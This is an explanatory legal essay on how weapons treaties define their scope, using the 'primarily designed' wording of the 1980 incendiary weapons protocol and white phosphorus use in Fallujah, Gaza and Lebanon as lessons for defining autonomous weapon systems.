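# Defining autonomous weapons by purpose, effects or function: lessons from incendiary weapons law

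## Three ways to define a weapon

A weapons treaty bans or restricts a particular kind of weapon, and its definition of that weapon determines what the rules cover. However strict the rules are, they do not apply to a weapon outside the definition. Governments now face this drafting problem with autonomous weapon systems, which are, broadly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. They can learn from a 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, which covers only munitions "primarily designed" to burn objects or people. Many states maintain that this "design-based definition", as Human Rights Watch (2017) calls it, excludes white phosphorus shells, which make smoke but also burn people.

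A definition can fail by under-inclusion, leaving out weapons that cause the harm a rule addresses, or by over-inclusion, covering weapons that do not. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, recommends that states first describe the whole category of autonomous weapons broadly, then identify the problematic applications, and only then choose a policy for those. Under this approach, over-inclusion is easier to repair, because the rules can exempt harmless weapons but cannot restrict weapons the definition leaves out. Some states seemed reluctant to define the category broadly, and the primer suggests this may be because they feared that a wide definition would cast doubt on weapons they already had or would soon have. That fear has some basis, because once a weapon falls within the definition,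 its owner has to argue for an exemption.

### The definitions

A design-purpose definition classifies a weapon by what its makers designed it, or primarily designed it, to do. The incendiary weapons protocol uses this type of definition.

An effects-based definition covers a weapon because of the harm it causes, whatever its designer intended. Human Rights Watch (2011) asked states to rewrite the incendiary weapons protocol in this form. A related protocol already comes close, since it bans any weapon whose "primary effect" is to injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. This wording is easily confused with a purpose-based one. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, uses both on a single web page, where it describes the ban once as covering weapons "designed to injure" with such fragments and once as covering weapons with that primary effect.

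A function-based definition covers a weapon because of the tasks it performs or can perform. UNIDIR cites the example of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, which identifies autonomous weapons by two "critical functions", selecting targets and attacking them. The legal consultant Natalie Nunn, in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), recommends "functional, effects-based drafting", treating function and effects as a single approach. The two are better kept apart because selecting a target is a task that may harm nobody, as when a ship's gun shoots down an incoming missile.

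Lawyers can also apply a use-based test, which depends on what someone used the weapon for on a given occasion. The test does not sort weapons into kinds, because the same object can pass it on one occasion but not another. Drafters sometimes combine it with a design-purpose definition. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), for example, proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used" in such a way that the presence of a person triggers them.

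### One smoke shell under each test

White phosphorus ignites on contact with air and gives off thick white smoke. Suppose an army has an artillery shell that scatters pieces of burning white phosphorus over a wide area to hide troops from the enemy. The shell is a multipurpose munition, meaning it has several military uses. Human Rights Watch's *Myths and Realities About Incendiary Weapons* (2018) lists marking, obscuring and signalling as the uses for which such munitions are "primarily designed".

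A design-purpose definition of incendiary weapons excludes the shell because its makers intended it to produce smoke. An effects-based definition covers it because it burns people, and Human Rights Watch judged the harm comparable to that of other incendiary weapons. But ordinary high-explosive shells also start fires, so a definition that covered anything causing burns would include much of an army's ammunition. The drafter therefore has to set a threshold, and states can argue about where it should be.

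A function-based definition can be applied only after the drafter has named the function. A shell that scatters a substance that burns in air meets a definition based on that function, but not one based on selecting a target, since it lands where the gun crew aimed it. For a munition this simple, function and effect nearly coincide, because burning is both the task and the harm. They differ when the function is something like target selection.

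Under the use-based test, the shell is an incendiary weapon if the crew fires it to burn people out of a trench, but not if they fire it to screen a retreat. Norwegian People's Aid's *Incendiary Weapons*, citing Human Rights Watch, reports that the United States and other governments regard white phosphorus munitions as outside the protocol even when soldiers use them intentionally to burn. This reading of "primarily designed" is at least consistent, because how a crew uses a shell doesn't change what its designer intended.

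### Purpose, intention and capability

Arguments about the smoke shell often go astray because people run together three facts about it.

The designer's purpose is a historical matter, documented in specifications and procurement papers. The state that owns the weapon usually also holds those papers, so outsiders can't easily dispute its account. A designer may also have had several purposes, which is why treaties add words like "primarily". The user's intention can change from one shot to the next, and investigators mostly have to infer it afterwards. Capability is what the object can physically do, and anyone with a sample and a test range can investigate it.

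Suppose a crew fires a white phosphorus shell to make smoke, and it sets a house alight. The shell's purpose and the crew's intention were both to make smoke, but the shell was also capable of starting a fire. If the same crew fires an identical shell to burn the house, only the intention has changed. A legal adviser who says "this is a smoke shell" may mean that the makers wanted smoke, that the crew wanted smoke, or that the shell produces only smoke, which is false for white phosphorus.

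Defining a weapon by capability alone tends to include too much, because most objects can do far more than anyone wants from them. A pickup truck, for example, can carry a machine gun. Defining a weapon by purpose tends to have the opposite problem and include too little.

### The convention and its experts

The incendiary weapons rules belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. The convention is a framework of general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols, on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons (Protocol III), blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States join each protocol individually. In July 2023, UNODA counted 126 parties to the convention, of which 115 had accepted Protocol III. Any party may propose a new protocol for weapons that the existing ones do not cover, and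 supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have tried to use this route.

The obstacle is the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus. Elvira Rosert's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief for the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, traces the practice to an accident in 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The convention requires states to adopt later protocols the same way, and the practice came to give every member a veto. In 1995, UN lawyers advised that the conference was free to choose another procedure. Rosert proposes two-thirds majority voting, though she grants that states are more likely to obey rules they have all accepted. When some members opposed bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, the governments that wanted those bans negotiated them outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2007–2008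 respectively.

When a definition requires consensus, a state that wants to keep a weapon can block any wording that covers it, or hold out for wording that does not. Nunn makes the broader point that waiting for consensus can mean accepting the least ambitious outcome that the most reluctant states will tolerate.

Since 2017 the CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which also works by consensus. Its 2023 mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), is to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result will be legally binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report includes a working characterization of systems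 "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". This description is provisional, and the group does not call it a legal definition.

In November 2026 the convention's 128 parties met to review it. Opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The GGE will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, so states still have time to change the definition. They will decide afterwards whether to make the instrument binding.

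### Duties that bind without a protocol

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to every weapon, including those that fall outside a protocol. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Planners and commanders must also take practical precautions to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and choosing weapons and tactics that reduce the harm. Article 2 of the CCW expressly preserves its parties' other legal obligations.

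Norwegian People's Aid's statement that using white phosphorus "is legal because it is designed to be used as a smoke screen" holds only under Protocol III. Human Rights Watch accepts that Protocol III does not cover white phosphorus munitions, but argues that bursting them in the air over populated areas is indiscriminate and violates international humanitarian law.

The owner of an excluded weapon avoids the specific rule. Protocol III forbids dropping incendiary weapons from aircraft on concentrations of civilians, so a pilot under that rule does not have to weigh harm against advantage. Under the general duties, somebody has to weigh expected harm against expected advantage for each attack, and opposing lawyers can dispute the result for years. How much under-inclusion matters therefore depends on how well the general duties work alone. Governments disagree about this for autonomous weapons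 too. JURIST reports that Russia considers them governed by existing IHL, while a majority at the November conference maintained that states had not written the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The ICRC holds that existing law strictly constrains autonomous weapons and that states also need new rules.

### What an autonomous weapon does

UN texts describe what an autonomous weapon does with three verbs, "identify", "select" and "engage". One example is a close-in weapon system, a gun that defends a warship against missiles. Its radar detects an object and measures its speed and course. Software compares those readings with a target profile, the set of sensed characteristics that leads the system to treat something as a target. If the readings match, the system has identified a possible target. If several objects match, it selects one. It then engages the target by firing. A sailor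 may be watching, ready to cancel the shot, but nobody has to approve it.

An autonomous weapon can be crude and need not use artificial intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because a mine also applies force in response to a sensor reading. The important feature, on the ICRC's account, is that the person who activates the weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will set it off, or exactly when and where. This makes the IHL duties harder to perform, because the commander has to judge every possible strike in advance and circumstances can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but has gone back to carrying ordinary passengers before the weapon strikes it.

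Autonomous weapons differ from similar systems because they select their own targets. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* contrasts them with software that advises a human who then chooses the target, and with weapons that only deliver force to a target a human has already chosen. A missile that steers itself to a tank picked by its operator is not an autonomous weapon in this sense. Writing the target profile does not count as choosing the target. Under a GGE draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a system still qualifies when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

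All this describes what a machine is doing at a given moment, which can change. UNIDIR points out that one object can have autonomous, automatic and human-operated modes, and that offensive and defensive systems may be physically identical, differing only in the conditions under which they may engage. A laser that shoots down incoming drones could fire on other targets if someone loosened those conditions. Where the conditions are set in software, an update can change them without changing the hardware. The smoke shell was easier to define in this respect because what it could do stayed the same between manufacture and firing.

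One of the examples in UNIDIR's primer raises almost the same problem as incendiary weapons. An army builds driverless supply trucks and fits them with sensors and a gun to defend the cargo from anyone trying to seize it. The primer describes such a truck as "not primarily designed to be a weapon system", but it can do essentially what an autonomous weapon does. Its makers designed it to carry food, much as the makers of the phosphorus shell designed it to make smoke. A definition based on purpose might therefore leave out weapons that do the same thing as the weapons it covers.

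## "Primarily designed" in the 1980 incendiary weapons protocol

The designer's purpose determines whether the phosphorus shell counts as an incendiary weapon, because Article 1 of Protocol III uses the words "primarily designed". The governments that worked towards that article from 1975 to 1980 were thinking of napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it hits and keeps burning.

American and South Vietnamese forces dropped about 388,000 tons of napalm bombs on Indochina between 1963 and 1973, according to Human Rights Watch, roughly twelve times as much as the Allies dropped on Korea. In 1967 American magazines began describing what napalm did to children, and in 1972 Nick Ut photographed a burned nine-year-old girl running from an attack. A human rights conference had already asked in 1968 for a study of whether the laws of war needed new rules, according to the United Nations' *Napalm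 and other incendiary weapons*. A 1972 General Assembly resolution, quoted by UNODA, called incendiary weapons "a category of arms viewed with horror". The same year, experts from nineteen governments suggested that the ICRC consult specialists on such weapons, and it convened government experts in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976.

### Ban or restriction

Meanwhile, a diplomatic conference in Geneva that was updating the Geneva Conventions also took up incendiary weapons. By its last session, in 1977, it had six rival proposals, which the Secretary-General summarised in the United Nations' *Incendiary and Other Specific Conventional Weapons* (1977). The proposal with the most sponsors was a ban that 21 states, including Sweden, Mexico, Egypt and Yugoslavia, had put forward in 1975. It exempted munitions that combined incendiary effects with penetration or fragmentation for use against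 aircraft, armoured vehicles and similar targets. Mexico's own proposal covered those munitions too. Sweden argued that the medical case for a ban was compelling and that partial restrictions tend to break down in combat.

Australia, Denmark and the Netherlands answered that a total ban was unrealistic. Their text forbade attacks on concentrations of civilians but let armies burn military targets inside towns if ground fighting was under way there or about to start. Indonesia objected that fire in a town spreads and nobody can contain it. One of the sponsors replied that if armies could not attack military targets in towns, their enemies would put targets there. Indonesia pointed out that armies could still hit those targets with other weapons.

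Human Rights Watch reports that Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States also challenged the "technical accuracy" of the UN and Red Cross studies and maintained that nobody could accurately measure the suffering. An internal British memorandum from 1978 stated frankly that Britain did not need incendiary weapons but its allies did, and advised rejecting both a total ban and a Norwegian proposal to ban their use against people. The memorandum recommended the Dutch proposal instead because it "codifie[d] existing law and practice". The Soviet bloc supported the ban in name but wanted to leave the matter to a world disarmament conference.

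These arguments were about how much use to forbid. Roach, a US Navy lawyer who sat on the American delegation, writes in *Certain Conventional Weapons Convention* that the United States joined the final round of talks as "a holding action" and devoted the 1980 session to making sure that it would be the last.

### Who wanted the phrase

Supporters of a ban used the phrase "primarily designed" in their own drafts, which suggests that it was not a concession to the military powers. As the Secretary-General summarized it, the ban that 21 states proposed in 1975 applied only to weapons "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. By the spring of 1979, the phrase was in every draft on incendiary weapons that the United Nations' *Report of the Preparatory Conference* (1979) reproduces, including a new text from thirteen states that would have prohibited all use.

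The exclusion for smoke shells has a similar history. The thirteen-state ban exempted munitions with "secondary or incidental incendiary effects", and gave illuminants, tracers, smoke and signalling systems as examples. Mexico again submitted its own stricter draft, which omitted the exemption for munitions that combine burning with other effects but still exempted smoke. The first Australian and Dutch draft, from 1978, had no exclusions, and the two governments added them in 1979.

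Neither that report nor the United Nations' *Report of the Working Group on Incendiary Weapons* (1980) gives any delegation's reason for the phrase. The UN report notes only that members reaffirmed their agreement on most of the definition. Roach explains that the records are thin because the delegates did their real bargaining in private and nobody kept summary records of the working groups. The most likely reason for the phrase is that supporters of a stricter rule needed a narrower definition. A government proposing to prohibit all use of incendiary weapons had to leave out ordinary explosive shells, which also start fires, or no army would have considered the proposal.

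Indonesia's draft kept "primarily designed" in its basic definition but worded the exemption differently, covering incendiaries "for purposes other than causing damage or injury", with illuminants, tracers and signal munitions as examples. If "purposes" meant the user's purposes, a crew that fired a phosphorus shell to burn people could not have relied on that exemption.

Human Rights Watch describes the gaps in the protocol as "unanticipated or dismissed" when states drafted it. The delegates did foresee that someone might abuse the exceptions. In the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980), they recorded an understanding that parties should interpret the exceptions in good faith and in a way that does not prejudice the protection of civilians. A lawyer can cite this understanding against a government that interprets the word "smoke" too broadly. However,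 it concerns only the exceptions, and a phosphorus shell must first meet the "primarily designed" test to count as an incendiary weapon.

### Article 1 clause by clause

In Article 1, "any weapon or munition" includes flamethrowers as well as the shells and bombs that carry a burning agent. To be covered, the weapon must be "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury to persons". Either purpose is enough, so a bomb designed to burn warehouses qualifies even if its makers never considered its effect on people. If a munition has several purposes, "primarily" means that one of these must be the main one. The article doesn't specify whose account of the main purpose counts, or what evidence would refute it, and Human Rights Watch concludes that coverage depends largely on how developers, manufacturers and users describe the weapon.

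The definition also requires the burning to result from flame or heat "produced by a chemical reaction of a substance delivered on the target". This excludes lasers, which heat a target with light, and nuclear weapons. It also excludes an ordinary bullet that punctures a fuel tank, since the fuel that burns was already there. Without the word "primarily", the definition so far could describe most things that burn.

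The first of two exclusions covers munitions that "may have incidental incendiary effects, such as illuminants, tracers, smoke or signalling systems". The 1979 drafts had "secondary or incidental", but "secondary" was gone by October 1980. The change could matter because an effect that an army values and sometimes seeks is secondary but hard to call incidental. The list can also be read as excluding either every smoke munition, because it names smoke, or only those whose incendiary effects really are incidental.

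The second exclusion, for combined-effects munitions, was the only part of the definition that the 1980 working group could not agree on. The thirteen-state draft had limited it to munitions for use against aircraft, armoured vehicles and similar targets. Jamaica and Mexico wanted to delete it to make the ban total. Denmark and Norway proposed a broader exemption, for any munition that relied "for its principal effect" on fragmentation, penetration or blast. During the 1980 session, one delegation proposed exempting munitions that produced such effects "and which also produce incendiary effects", without requiring the non-incendiary effects to be the principal ones. That wording might have exempted a firebomb whose casing threw fragments, and some delegations protested that it broadened the exceptions at civilians' expense.

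The working group reported on 2 October with three alternatives in brackets. By 10 October the drafting committee had a fourth, which the conference adopted. The United Nations text exempts munitions "designed to combine" penetration, blast or fragmentation with an additional incendiary effect, provided that this effect "is not specifically designed to cause burn injury to persons" and is meant for use against military objectives such as armoured vehicles, aircraft and installations. Between those dates, design language replaced the "principal effect" test, which came closest to an effects-based definition. The delegates could define a weapon by its effects, since they had agreed unanimously on the ban on undetectable fragments. A sponsor of that ban explained in 1977 that it would not cover a mine merely because the mine had a plastic casing.

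The table below applies the clauses to four munitions.

| Munition | Primarily designed to burn? | Burns by chemical reaction? | Exclusion that applies | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napalm bomb | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| White phosphorus smoke shell | No, to make smoke | Yes | Incidental effects | No, on the usual reading |
| Tracer round | No, to show gunners where their bullets go | Yes | Incidental effects | No |
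| Thermobaric weapon | Usually no, to kill and destroy by blast | Yes | Combined effects, unless the makers specifically meant the heat to burn people | Usually no |

All four burn by chemical reaction, so the mechanism does nothing to separate them, and the designer's purpose does all the sorting.

Napalm is an easy case for the purpose test, and it shows an advantage over defining weapons by their ingredients, the alternative that delegates considered. Several drafts defined a subclass of "flame weapons" by ingredients, typically a gelled hydrocarbon. By 1980 these definitions had expanded to include ungelled hydrocarbons, organometallic substances and anything with similar effects, presumably because the formula could be changed. *Baptized by Fire* (Callan and Henry 2015) describes such a change. The Pentagon maintained that it had destroyed its last napalm in April 2001, yet in the 2003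 invasion of Iraq American aircraft dropped the Mark 77, a firebomb "remarkably similar" to napalm. A Marine colonel said that his pilots had "napalmed" the approaches to two bridges. Lawyers could have disputed whether the bomb's fuel mixture met a definition based on ingredients, but Protocol III clearly covers the Mark 77 because its makers designed it to burn things.

The smoke shell falls outside the definition both because its makers designed it primarily to produce smoke and because the first exclusion names smoke. Deleting the exclusion would therefore change little while "primarily designed" remained. A tracer round falls outside the definition for the same two reasons, but much less is at stake. Its small charge burns behind the bullet and can set dry grass alight.

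Thermobaric weapons are harder to classify. They spread fuel into the air and ignite it, which produces a long, powerful blast and intense heat. Delegates in the 1970s treated a close relative, the fuel-air explosive, as a blast weapon. Sweden and Switzerland proposed restricting it in 1977, citing animal experiments that suggested almost nobody inside the cloud would survive. The United States did not think the facts justified any restriction, and in 1980 the conference ran out of time to consider the matter. A government can therefore say that its thermobaric rockets are designed for blast and that the burns are additional. But the Russian army calls its thermobaric rocket launcher, the TOS-1, a "heavy flamethrower". Opposing lawyers could use the name as evidence of purpose, although renaming the weapon would not change its effects. If the lawyers showed that the makers specifically meant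 the heat to burn people, the weapon would lose the second exclusion, but they would still have to prove that burning was its primary purpose.

### Air-delivered and ground-launched weapons

Article 2 sets the rules on use, which are strict in one respect. No party may make civilians or civilian objects the target of incendiary weapons in any circumstances, which general law already forbade. Nor may it use air-delivered incendiary weapons against a military objective within a concentration of civilians, whatever precautions it takes. The working group meant "concentration of civilians" to give commanders a "word picture" and set no minimum number of people. The definition includes cities, columns of refugees and groups of nomads.

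For ground-launched weapons the rule is weaker. An army may fire them at a military objective within a concentration of civilians if the objective is "clearly separated" from the civilians and the army takes all feasible precautions to limit the fire to it. The wording is awkward because the objective must be both inside the concentration and separate from it. A barracks surrounded by open ground in the middle of a city might qualify, but people could argue in each case about how much open ground is enough. Article 2 also protects forests and other plant cover, unless soldiers use them for concealment or they are themselves military objectives. The Soviet Union brought this idea to the 1980 session.

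The distinction between air and ground came out of bargaining over napalm. The first Australian and Dutch draft restricted only aerial attacks with flame munitions, and allowed even those where ground forces were fighting. The second removed that exception. In the 1980 working group, some delegations still wanted to limit the rule to air-delivered flame weapons, saying this "would meet the main concern of the public". Others wanted to delete "air-delivered" so that the prohibition would also cover artillery. The conference compromised by applying the prohibition to all incendiary weapons, but only when delivered from the air. Defenders of the distinction argued that air attacks had the most injurious consequences. That was a fair description of Vietnam, but the argument is weaker for modern rocket launchers, which can scatter burning material over a wide area in one salvo. Norwegian People's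 Aid (2024) calls the distinction illogical.

The wars in Syria and Ukraine show how the distinction works in practice. Human Rights Watch documented 22 incendiary attacks by the Syrian-Russian coalition in Syria in 2017. All but two used Soviet-made ZAB submunitions, mostly from air-dropped bombs. The submunitions contain thermite, a metal-based mixture that burns at very high temperatures. Forces in both countries have also fired incendiary versions of the Grad, a Soviet-designed 122 mm artillery rocket, whose warhead scatters capsules of a similar mixture. The capsules' only function is to burn, so the rocket meets Article 1 as clearly as a napalm bomb does, without any need to argue about what its makers intended.

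The legal difference comes entirely from Article 2. If a party to the protocol drops thermite from the air on a military post in an inhabited town, it breaks the rule. If it fires thermite at the same post from a rocket launcher, it can still argue that the post was clearly separate from the houses and that the gunners took precautions. Russia and Ukraine are both parties, but Callan and Henry note that Syria is not, so neither rule bound the Syrian government as a matter of treaty law. Rewriting the definition would not change how the protocol treats the rockets. It could bring phosphorus shells under the protocol, but usually only under the weaker rule for ground-launched weapons, because artillery usually fires them.

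Reservations can weaken Article 2 as well. When the United States joined the protocol in 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons against military objectives among civilians where it judged they would cause fewer casualties or less collateral damage than the alternatives. American officials cited the example of a biological weapons plant, where intense heat would destroy agents that an ordinary explosion might spread.

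### Burning soldiers

Protocol III has no rule protecting combatants. The working group tried to write one, and its chairman proposed two compromise texts. One would have banned attacks on soldiers with incendiary weapons unless the soldiers were in armoured vehicles, bunkers, caves or similar positions. The other would have allowed such attacks only within 50 kilometres of the enemy lines. Neither won general support. Some delegations refused any restriction on using these weapons against combatants, and one maintained that the general rules were sufficient. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden then submitted a draft resolution on the subject, but the conference only took note of it.

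The ICRC nevertheless holds that customary law, which binds states through their general practice whether or not they have signed a treaty, restricts incendiary weapons. Rule 85 of its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law forbids their anti-personnel use when a less harmful weapon could feasibly put the person out of action. Under this rule, soldiers may use a flamethrower against a bunker that no other weapon can reach, but not against people in the open whom they could shoot.

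The positions that governments took in 1980 are the main evidence against the rule. States that had just refused to write a restriction into a treaty are unlikely to have believed that custom already imposed one. The British memorandum of 1978, which advised rejecting a ban on use against personnel, is further evidence. However, the ICRC's formula is less restrictive than what Norway sought, and it resembles the older general prohibition on unnecessary suffering. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare treated fire weapons as lawful against targets that required them, so long as soldiers did not use them to cause unnecessary suffering. On that basis, an American lawyer could accept most of what the ICRC wants and still deny that a special rule applies to incendiary weapons. The ICRC's rule also does not solve the earlier problem, because anyone applying it must first decide which weapons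 count as incendiary.

### The case for the wording

The best defence of "primarily designed" is that it let armies keep ammunition they were not going to give up. Smoke hides infantry crossing open ground, and tracers let gunners correct their aim. Including these in the definition would have required every army to change how it fights to restrict one family of bombs. The conference was also trying to proceed by consensus, and the American delegation wanted to limit new restrictions, so a broad definition could have prevented agreement on the protocol's one strong rule, the ban on using air-delivered incendiary weapons among civilians.

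The drafts support this defence up to a point. Sweden and Mexico did not want to protect Western arsenals, yet they exempted smoke and tracers even from a total ban. They evidently thought the exemption a reasonable concession, or did not see it as a concession at all. But the drafts also show that governments fought over rules on use and over combined-effects munitions, and hardly at all over smoke. It is therefore difficult to credit the smoke exclusion with winning any government's agreement, since none is on record as having threatened to withhold it. A narrower exemption, limited to shells that soldiers actually fire to make smoke, would also have let armies keep their smokescreens. Indonesia's draft came close to such an exemption, but the conference adopted the wording of the other drafts.

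## White phosphorus in Fallujah, Gaza and Lebanon

Whether the smoke exclusion has done harm depends on what phosphorus shells do to people nearby, and on whether a different definition would have stopped soldiers from firing them. American forces used them in the Iraqi city of Fallujah in 2004. Israeli forces used them in Gaza in 2008–09 and have used them in southern Lebanon since October 2023. Investigators have identified the same American design, the 155 mm M825 artillery shell, in all three places.

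### What the shell does

White phosphorus ignites on contact with oxygen, reaches about 815°C and burns until it is used up or cut off from air. The burning produces the smoke, so a phosphorus shell cannot make smoke without making fire. The smoke lasts about seven minutes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uncontrolled Burn* (2026), written with a Harvard Law School clinic.

The M825 bursts in the air and scatters 116 felt wedges soaked in phosphorus, which burn as they fall. According to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2026), they land across a circle 125 to 250 metres wide, depending on the height and angle of the burst. That is an area of 1.2 to 4.9 hectares. If the wedges landed evenly on a district of houses with 100-square-metre roofs, there would be about one wedge per roof at the tightest spread and one for every four roofs at the widest. The spread helps build a smokescreen quickly,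 but the gun crew cannot choose which roofs the wedges hit.

Phosphorus burns are more dangerous than ordinary burns of the same size. Phosphorus dissolves in fat, so it penetrates deep into the skin and can burn to the bone, according to Forensic Architecture's *White Phosphorus*. It can also enter the bloodstream and cause several organs to fail. Human Rights Watch reports that burns on only 10 per cent of the body are often fatal. A burn of a given size covers a larger share of a child's body than an adult's. The smoke irritates the eyes and can damage the lungs. First aid is to douse the burn and keep it wet, but Callan and Henry point out that people in a war zone may have no running water.

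White phosphorus fragments left in a wound can catch fire again. In 2009 an American military hospital in Afghanistan treated Razia, an eight-year-old girl, without knowing she still had phosphorus on her face and in her throat. When the staff put an oxygen mask on her, the phosphorus reignited and the mask melted. Flames came out of her wounds as the doctors scraped away dead tissue. She survived after more than fifteen operations.

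### Fallujah, 2004

After American troops assaulted Fallujah in November 2004, news reports accused them of using illegal weapons. The State Department replied in December that phosphorus shells "are not outlawed" and that American forces had used them "very sparingly in Fallujah, for illumination purposes". It added that gunners had fired them into the air at night to light up enemy positions, not at enemy fighters. *The Use of White Phosphorus Munitions by U.S. Military Forces in Iraq*, a legal analysis from the American Society of International Law, quotes this statement.

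A few months later, three soldiers from an infantry task force's fire support team published a different account in the US Army magazine *Field Artillery*. Their article, *TF 2-2 IN FSE AAR* (Cobb, LaCour and Hight, 2005), reviewed the task force's artillery and mortar fire in the battle. The gunners had used white phosphorus to screen troops at two breaches, and later as "a potent psychological weapon" against insurgents in trenches and foxholes when high explosive was not working. In what they called "shake and bake" missions, they fired phosphorus to drive the insurgents out and high explosive to kill them. The blog Daily Kos (2005) reproduced the key passage that November.

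The matter became a major story only in November 2005, when the Italian broadcaster RAI showed a documentary about the battle. Lieutenant Colonel Steve Boylan, an American military spokesman in Baghdad, then told Democracy Now! (2005) that phosphorus was for "obscuration", and that he knew of no cases in which troops had deliberately targeted people with it. By the end of the month, the Pentagon's Major Todd Vician had acknowledged to the Los Angeles Times (2005) that troops had also used it "to flush out dug-in insurgents from spider holes and trenches", which he said was lawful. In a correction to its original statement, republished by the New Zealand news site Scoop, the State Department withdrew the claim about illumination and cited the *Field Artillery* article.

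Article 1's list of exempt munitions includes illuminants and smoke, so the first official account and Boylan's each described an exempt use. Flushing people out of trenches is not on the list. But most of the public argument was about whether phosphorus was a banned chemical weapon. The defence analyst John Pike said in a radio interview carried by Michigan Public (2005) that it was an incendiary weapon instead. That is fair in ordinary English, but Protocol III defines the term more narrowly.

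There is much better evidence of what the gunners in Fallujah intended than of whom they hurt. The Pentagon denied Italian reports that troops had used phosphorus against civilians, and there is no reliable count of the people it burned. Forensic Architecture says such munitions are widely known to start many fires at once, hit civilians with falling debris and contaminate the ground for a long time. Those findings draw on Gaza as well as Fallujah, so they cannot establish whom the phosphorus hurt in Fallujah.

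### Gaza, 2008–09

Israel maintained that it fired phosphorus shells in Gaza to make smoke and that this was lawful. Human Rights Watch found that the shells killed at least 12 civilians and left dozens with deep burns and respiratory damage.

On 4 January 2009, three phosphorus shells hit the Abu Halima family's house in northern Gaza. Five family members died in the attack, including a 15-month-old baby. Muhammed Abu Halima, 24, found the charred bodies of his father and three brothers. His wife Ghada, whose clothes had caught fire, died of her burns nearly three months later. Their two-year-old daughter Farah survived with scars over 80 per cent of her body.

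Israeli forces also burst phosphorus shells over the Gaza City headquarters of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The attack injured three people, and the fires destroyed warehouses that held food aid and $3.7 million in medical supplies. A security guard described moving cars out of a burning garage and fighting fires that were still flaring up the next morning. Many doctors and nurses in Gaza had never seen phosphorus burns and at first treated them as ordinary burns.

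A UN fact-finding mission led by the judge Richard Goldstone investigated later that year. It called the use of phosphorus in civilian areas "reckless", but accepted that international law did not prohibit the substance "at this stage". It recommended that states seriously consider banning phosphorus "as an obscurant", a use that Article 1 exempts. The mission evidently thought even smokescreens were too dangerous in a city. In 2010 the CCW's members discussed incendiary weapons at their annual meeting for the first time since adopting Protocol III.

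### Lebanon since October 2023

Israeli forces resumed firing white phosphorus in October 2023, after the Hamas-led attacks on Israel. Human Rights Watch verified a video of white phosphorus shells bursting over Gaza City's port, and two videos from 10 October of shells near the Lebanese border. It judged that the crews at the border were apparently using them to make smoke, mark targets or signal.

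By June 2024, the organisation had verified phosphorus use in at least 17 Lebanese municipalities, and in at least five of them burning material had landed on the roofs of homes. Lebanon's health ministry counted 173 people injured by phosphorus up to 28 May 2024. However, according to a Human Rights Watch text republished by Informed Comment (2024), researchers obtained no evidence of burn injuries, only accounts of possible lung damage. The two findings are compatible if most of the injured had breathed smoke. Still, the Lebanese evidence is stronger for fires and smoke than for the burns that made phosphorus notorious.

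The best-documented recent attack took place on 3 March 2026 in Yohmor, a town in southern Lebanon. An image shows at least two phosphorus shells bursting over a residential district, and Human Rights Watch identified the smoke pattern as that of the M825. Photographs show civil defence workers putting out fires in at least two homes and a car, all within a 160-metre radius. The workers belonged to an organisation affiliated with Hezbollah, the armed group Israel was fighting, but Human Rights Watch confirmed the locations itself and concluded that phosphorus wedges had probably caused the fires. It has not verified whether anyone was present or hurt. Israel had ordered the residents to leave that morning. The Defense Post's *HRW Accuses Israel of 'Unlawfully' Using White Phosphorus in New Lebanon Attacks* (2026) reports that the Israeli military replied that it was "currently unaware and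 cannot confirm" the use of such shells.

The Yohmor attack was one of many. Ahmad Baydoun, a researcher at the Delft University of Technology, verified 22 incidents involving 33 phosphorus munitions in southern Lebanon between March and May 2026. His archive, which goes back to October 2023, records 286 bursts in 189 incidents, though Human Rights Watch has not independently verified those from 2023 and 2024. Lebanese state media reported more phosphorus shelling on 25 September 2026 (Chouiref, 2026, *Israeli forces use phosphorus shells in southern Lebanon attacks*).

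Unburned phosphorus can stay dangerous after fighting ends. In 2024 the Mines Advisory Group, a charity that clears explosives, found remnants in southern Lebanon that had not yet ignited.

### Three readings of Protocol III

The Israeli military has said that its white phosphorus shells are for making smokescreens rather than starting fires, and that the law does not define them as incendiary weapons. The United States goes further and treats white phosphorus munitions as outside the incendiary weapons protocol even when soldiers fire them to burn a target.

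The wording supports this position well, since "primarily designed" describes the munition, and Article 2 of the protocol covers use separately. The exclusion for incidental effects also lists smoke. Human Rights Watch largely accepts this reading and therefore wants states to change the text, although at one point in its 2026 report it says only that the protocol "does not clearly encompass" phosphorus munitions.

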